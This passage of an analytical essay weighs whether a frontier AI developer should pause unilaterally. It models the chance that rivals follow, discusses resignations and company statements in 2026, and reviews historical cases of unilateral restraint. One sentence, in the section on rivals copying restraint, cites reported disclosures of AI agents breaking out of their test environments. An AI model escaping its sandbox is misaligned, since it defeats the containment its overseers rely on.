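Irving thinks a conditional promise to pause is harder for a company than pausing alone, although most people would expect the reverse because the promise requires nothing until rivals stop. To keep such a promise, a company has to decide what would count as a pause by its rivals, judge from ambiguous evidence whether they have paused, and predict how they would respond to its own decision. Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. A company that simply pauses can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and agree on a common definition with others later.

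Anthropic admits in its safety policy that it will often lack the information its conditional promises depend on, which supports Irving's point. Conditional statements have also achieved little so far. Hassabis and Amodei both spoke in favour of a joint pause in January 2026, but no such pause was in place by December.

Under Irving's plan, the company still has to judge whether its rivals have followed before it decides whether to restart. But if the evidence is unclear, it stays paused by default, whereas a company with a conditional promise keeps building. Pressure from investors might still lead the paused company to restart quickly.

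Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* also notes that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. A company can stop its own training runs without an agreement, although publicly inviting rivals to stop too might raise the same antitrust issue.

### How likely others must be to follow

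Much of this dispute comes down to one number, the chance that stopping brings others to stop. Take the earlier case of a careful developer with one rival, where staying in the race carries an absolute risk of 17.5% and stopping alone carries 20%. Suppose that a mutual pause would lower the risk to 10%. If q is the chance that the rival follows, the risk from stopping is

q × 10% + (1 − q) × 20%.

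This is below 17.5% when q is above 25%. In general, the chance needed is

(risk if nobody follows − risk of staying in) / (risk if nobody follows − risk if others follow).

The table keeps the risk of staying in at 17.5% and varies the other two.

| Risk if nobody follows | Others follow, risk falls to 5% | Falls to 10% | Falls to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| 20% | 17% | 25% | 50% |
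| 25% | 38% | 50% | 75% |

The bottom row fits Decker's prediction. If the careful developer stops and several rivals remain, they may keep racing one another just as hard, and the risk could then be 25%. The last column could describe rivals who slow down without stopping. A company that expects both should stop only if it is at least 75% confident that rivals will follow.

If a company has several rivals, all of them may have to stop too. If three rivals decide independently, each would need to be 63% likely to stop for there to be a 25% chance that all three do. In practice, rivals watch one another, so a second company's decision to stop could make a third much more likely to do the same.

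Alexander's Plan C raises the chance needed, because it makes staying in safer. Suppose the careful developer is ahead half the time when AI becomes dangerous, and when ahead, it spends its whole lead on research that removes risk at a rate of 70% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for the first months after a capable system exists. With a lead of one month, the risk of staying in falls from 17.5% to 17.0%, and the chance needed rises from 25% to 30%. With six months, the risk falls to 15.2% and the chance needed rises to 48%. Alexander's case for staying is therefore much stronger with the six-month lead in his example than with the lead CA23 expects.

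The option to restart limits how much a developer can lose by pausing. If no rival pauses too, the developer can rejoin the race having lost some ground, and the pause will only have lowered its chance of finishing first.

| Chance of finishing first after restarting | Risk if nobody follows | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no ground lost) | 17.5% | 0% |
| 48% | 17.8% | 4% |
| 45% | 18.3% | 9% |
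| 40% | 19% | 17% |
| 33% or less | 20% | 25% |

In the last row, restarting is no safer than staying out, so the developer might as well stay out. In the other rows, a pause short enough that the developer loses little ground is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position. That is a good objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to a pause that ends before the developer's position has changed much.

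A country that stops might also persuade a rival to stop by making a believable threat to restart, even if the rival would exploit a permanent stop. In the two-player game with a 10% risk, the rival does better by racing on if the first country has stopped for good. But if the first country will soon restart unless the rival stops too, racing on leads back to a race worth −0.4 to each, whereas a mutual pause is worth 0. The rival then does better by stopping, unless its head start has raised its chance of winning above 72%.

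All these figures are for the case where a mutual pause is impossible while the careful developer keeps building. If there were a 10% chance of a mutual pause anyway, perhaps because governments might impose one, the 25% would rise to 32.5%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander as claiming that SURA makes a global pause less likely. If that claim is right, stopping is the worse choice in this example whatever the other figures are.

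### Lost time, resignations and the moral objection

Mowshowitz grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the ways to survive involve Plan C. But he thinks SURA and Plan C compete less than Alexander suggests. Extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C. He expects reasonable forms to help it on balance, though he is unsure.

One of his reasons is that advancing AI capabilities uses up the time left before the dangerous point. Rivals learn from the leader's work, so a company that builds up its lead may also bring that point closer for everyone. In the earlier calculation, if the company's departure delayed the rival by seven months, the risk of stopping alone fell to 18.8% with slow safety research and 13.3% with fast research. With slow research, stopping would then be safer if the chance of others following was above 15%, rather than 25%.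 With fast research, it would be safer even if nobody followed. A single American company's departure would probably cause a much shorter delay.

He also says that people who leave the major developers and raise the alarm "obviously" have an effect. An employee's decision needs its own calculation, because the company goes on without the employee. Suppose the company has 1,000 careful employees, and its own risk would rise from 10% to its rival's 25% if they all left. The absolute risk would rise from 17.5% to 25%, so each departure adds an average of 0.0075 percentage points. A mutual pause would remove 7.5 points, so a resignation makes the world safer if it raises the chance of a mutual pause by more than 0.1 percentage points.

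Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September may well have passed that test. His announcement had 172 million views by the time *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) was published, and *Time* ran a cover story about the alarm inside the industry, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). Coxon had also worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so Anthropic lost little safety work when he left. A safety researcher who resigned unnoticed would make things slightly worse. The effect of resigning probably also shrinks as more people do it, since the fiftieth resignation is less newsworthy than the first, but each one still leaves the company with fewer people who will object to a bad decision.

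Mowshowitz's moral objection does not depend on any of these chances. He is not a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks that building something that might kill everyone does look evil by a deontologist's standards. People who accept those standards should stop even if they are certain that nobody will follow, much as Williams thought George could refuse the chemical weapons job. Mowshowitz also makes a weaker claim, that anyone who keeps building needs "a damn good reason". This matters even to someone who judges only by results. The chance needed in the examples runs from almost nothing to 75% and nobody can measure the inputs, so the decision may depend on which side has to prove its case.

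Pace and Alexander disagree about which comparisons fit. Besides war and nuclear disarmament, Pace quotes two milder analogies from Alexander. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out if that would let the Republicans win. He also stays on Twitter, which he hates, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

Pace replies with cases where the lesser evil could also kill everyone. In one, any use of more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough to blackmail the world, and Thirdistan is racing to build its own first so that it can disarm Badistan. In another, an addictive social network is killing its users, and a second company is building an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everybody has joined. Pace asks whether anyone should support the second project.

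Alexander's analogies assume that if one side stops, nobody will follow. Republicans would not withdraw if the Democrats did, and Russia would not go home if Ukraine surrendered. If the chance of being followed is zero and staying in is safer than leaving, he is right that stopping alone only helps the worse side. But Irving's proposal depends on that chance being above zero, so the analogies do not rebut it. Pace's analogies show that Thirdistan should not be rewarded, but they leave open whether, if nobody can stop Badistan, the world would be safer with Thirdistan in the race or out of it.

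### Whether rivals have copied restraint

The most direct evidence on how AI companies respond to one another comes from 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, and warned that slowing down alone could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

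OpenAI responded quickly once the subject became front-page news. Three days after Coxon resigned, there were reports that Altman had talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause with rivals. The next day, he told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside. He accepted that a shift towards safety would mean giving something up, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). By 15 September he was promising that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but he distinguished pacing from stopping, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*.

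It is hard to say what caused this. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the change to the resignations, the public warnings, and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI was also short of computing power that week and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it may have given up less than usual by slowing down. Coxon's resignation was a warning, not a company's pause. The episode shows that raising awareness can change what a rival's chief executive says within days, but it is much weaker evidence that a company's pause would lead others to pause.

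OpenAI's own pause in September is closer to a real test, because Altman hoped rivals would follow. Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, though Amodei said this was not a response to any incident. No leading developer stopped altogether. These were all American companies, and Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China has yet to be made "properly scared".

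Companies have more readily copied less demanding forms of restraint. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within nine months. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, says Anthropic probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Anthropic had those effects while it stayed in the race, so they support Amodei's case for staying as much as they support the hope that a pause would spread.

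Older cases go both ways.

| Restraint by one party | What others did |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union halts nuclear tests, March 1958 | The United States and Britain went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. By early November all three had stopped, until 1961 |
| The United States renounces biological weapons, 1969 | The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme |
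| American scientists suspend some recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Other scientists held back until there were safety guidelines |
| The Soviet Union halts nuclear tests, 1985 | The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after 18 months |
| The United States withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | The Soviet Union announced similar steps eight days later |
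| OpenAI withholds its full GPT-2 language model, February 2019 | Two students published their own version in August, and OpenAI released the original in November |

These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so the share that others copied is not an estimate of q. They do suggest that copying is more likely when rivals have their own reasons to stop or would give up little. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up and had its own reasons to gather in scattered weapons. The biologists of 1974 gave up a few experiments for a few months. In 1985, by contrast, the American government thought it needed its tests. AI looks more like the 1985 case, because AI companies and their governments place a very high value on what they would give up.

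In the biological weapons case, the Soviet Union appeared to stop too but did not, so a company or country that holds off because its rival seems to have stopped may be mistaken about the rival. The 1958 halts in testing are more favorable to Irving's argument, because the failure of one in the spring did not prevent a joint one in the autumn.

Rivals may also become more likely to follow a pause as the technology becomes more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose rival has stopped will stop too only once the danger outweighs its own gain from further progress. If companies behave like this, Decker is right that a very early pause would achieve little. But Plan C leaves the pause so late that rivals might have only the developer's lead of one or two months to notice, decide and agree on inspections.

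Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, and soon. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This is Irving's plan carried out by a country. It depends on a government being willing to restart, which worries Barnett much more than it worries Katja Grace. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

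Companies have so far tried much smaller measures. Lifland estimates, using a model, that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. A delay that gives up so little of the lead is worth making even if a rival is unlikely to copy it, but a rival that did copy it would also be delayed by only a few days. A stop long enough to negotiate over would use up far more of the lead. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so the American government could keep such an offer open for several months, but a company whose closest rivals are only weeks behind would have to restart almost at once.
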